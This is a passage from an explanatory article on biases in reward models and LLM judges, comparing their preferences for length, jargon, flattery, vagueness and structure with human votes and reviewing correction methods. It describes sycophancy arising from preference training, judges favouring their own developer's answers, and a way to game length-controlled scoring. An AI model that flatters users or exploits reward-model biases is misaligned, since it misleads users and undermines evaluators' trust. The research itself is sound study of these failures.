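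The episode fits the mechanism above, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Users also give a thumbs-up to a single reply rather than choosing between two.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues had both people and models judge the edited pairs described earlier, to see where their preferences differed. They tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of preferences called Skywork. They also tested three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

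| Exaggerated feature | People chose the exaggerated version | Reward models chose it | Reward models disagreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | – |
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly less than people | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | probably under a third | about 61% | over 50% |

The human figure for vagueness is inferred from the study's averages. The human percentages come from 85 to 98 pairs per feature, so each could easily be off by several points.

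Reward models, like people, preferred more structured responses. They also leaned towards responses edited to exaggerate length or vagueness, which people usually rejected. People often favour longer answers in ordinary votes, but these edits mostly added padding, which readers of padded image descriptions also disliked.

Reward models can match people's overall rate of choosing a trait and still disagree with them on individual pairs. They chose the flattering version nearly as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges who each picked it at random half the time would disagree on 50%. For jargon, the reward models did no better than the disagreement of about 48% that unrelated choices at the rates in the table would produce. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for computer code, where a model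 can reproduce the spread of human opinions without learning what decides particular cases.

The three model judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, much more often than the reward models did. They also favoured vague answers more than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn small imbalances in their training data into exaggerated preferences. Across the five features, exaggeration correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. But the problem with jargon seems different. In the Skywork sample, when only one answer had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models chose the answer with jargon in 47.5% of the edited pairs, which is close to the rate in their training data, while people judged those pairs very differently. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with technical knowledge.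 People seem to notice when the edits break that link, but the reward models don't seem to detect it.

The results for vagueness and structure warrant some caution. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They had asked GPT-4o to make these answers sound comprehensive without giving enough detail, so they were unlikely to prefer them. The published prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a printing error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the structure pairs didn't test the effect of structure.

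### People and model judges on ordinary answers

Edited pairs can't show how often people and model judges differ in practice. Early comparisons on ordinary answers, such as *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), used factors the researchers had chosen in advance and found that people and models weigh several of them differently. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) reports that models match human preferences more closely when they judge texts than when they write them.

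*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the factors behind model judges' preferences, as Movva and colleagues had done for human votes. The researchers collected 27,734 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the answers in each pair. The models agreed with people about 70% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree with each other in many studies.

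Among the remaining differences, fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request helped an answer about six points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. All three models favoured answers based on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. People were also less averse than the models to answers that framed a situation as a chance for personal growth rather than in terms of emotions and empathy.

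GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. Part of this gap may come from safety standards that GPT-5.1 shares with OpenAI's other models, rather than from favouritism. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't, only one of the two answers fulfilled a harmful request.

The gap was much wider on Reddit. Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge 10,418 pairs of comments from two forums. Users of the academic forum tended to favour concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal ones. On the legal forum, users highly rated automated replies that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. GPT-5.1 also favoured self-help less than users did. A comment gained about 16 points more with GPT-5.1 than with users when it explained facts or formal procedures rather than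 suggesting surveillance equipment or a lawsuit.

GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Either it systematically prefers what these users reject, or the data contain an error, such as swapped winners and losers. A swap would also reverse the finding about academics. However, Movva and colleagues separately found that Reddit users reward concise advice and informal language, which supports the published direction. The votes may also mostly reflect which comment came first, which GPT-5.1 couldn't know, but that should push agreement towards 50% rather than below it.

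The named factors predicted the model judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for a neural network trained directly on the same texts. Most of what is predictable about the judges' choices therefore still has no human-readable description.

### Correcting a model judge's scores

The simplest remedy leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results. In AlpacaEval, the test set mentioned earlier, GPT-4 Turbo judges other models' answers against its own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the ones they competed against. This is the same idea as style control for human votes. They fitted

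$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_{\text{length}}}{\text{sd}} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

$\theta$ is the model's strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, $\phi$ is the weight of length, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is the weight of that difficulty for this model. The tanh function levels off, so an extra paragraph has less effect when the length gap is already large. Setting the length difference to zero removes the middle term, and the remaining terms give the corrected win rate.

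Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the correlation between win rates and Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, gave length more weight than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because the voters like length too.

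Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most places, as we'd expect if their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers. But the correction created a new way to cheat: a developer could shorten the answers to questions the model handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the low win rate to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of $\phi$ to prevent this.

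### Changing what the reward model learns

When a language model is learning from a biased reward model, developers have to change the data or the training, because adjusting a ranking doesn't help.

Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by discarding pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer lost as often as it won. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers were shorter than before training, at 148 tokens, and beat those of the model trained without balancing 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had almost no basis other than length for predicting preferences. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length, from 0.67 to 0.62.

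Deleting formatted text wastes even more data. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of theirs when they removed every pair with bold type or lists. They instead trained a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The last three columns show accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, excluding pairs in which formatting could indicate the correct answer.

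| Treatment | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate score for formatting | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The second method removed nearly all of the bias without a clear loss of accuracy, but it also removes credit for formatting that helps the reader.

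Kim and colleagues tried to preserve people's mix of preferences instead of removing one. They first had GPT-4o guess which qualities, such as clarity or conciseness, had decided each original choice. In later rounds, they used written instructions to prompt the model for answers with the same overall mix. Answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 for the ordinary method, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 13.1% to 15.2%. Penalising length directly reduced the average only to 1,689, or 1,613 with a second technique. The method depends on GPT-4o's guesses and on a fixed list of qualities, so it can't preserve a preference that the list leaves out.

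Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on edited pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per fault cut the average gap between how often reward models and people preferred answers with the fault from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement with the human majority fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

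Almost all of that improvement came from jargon and vagueness, where disagreement fell by 17 and 23 points. For structure and flattery, it rose by about 4 points each, which could be due to chance. The reward models had already matched people's liking for structure, and training on the new pairs made them favor it less. For length, they chose the longer version 15 points less often, but disagreement fell by only 3.4 points because they were hardly better at predicting which longer answers people would reject.
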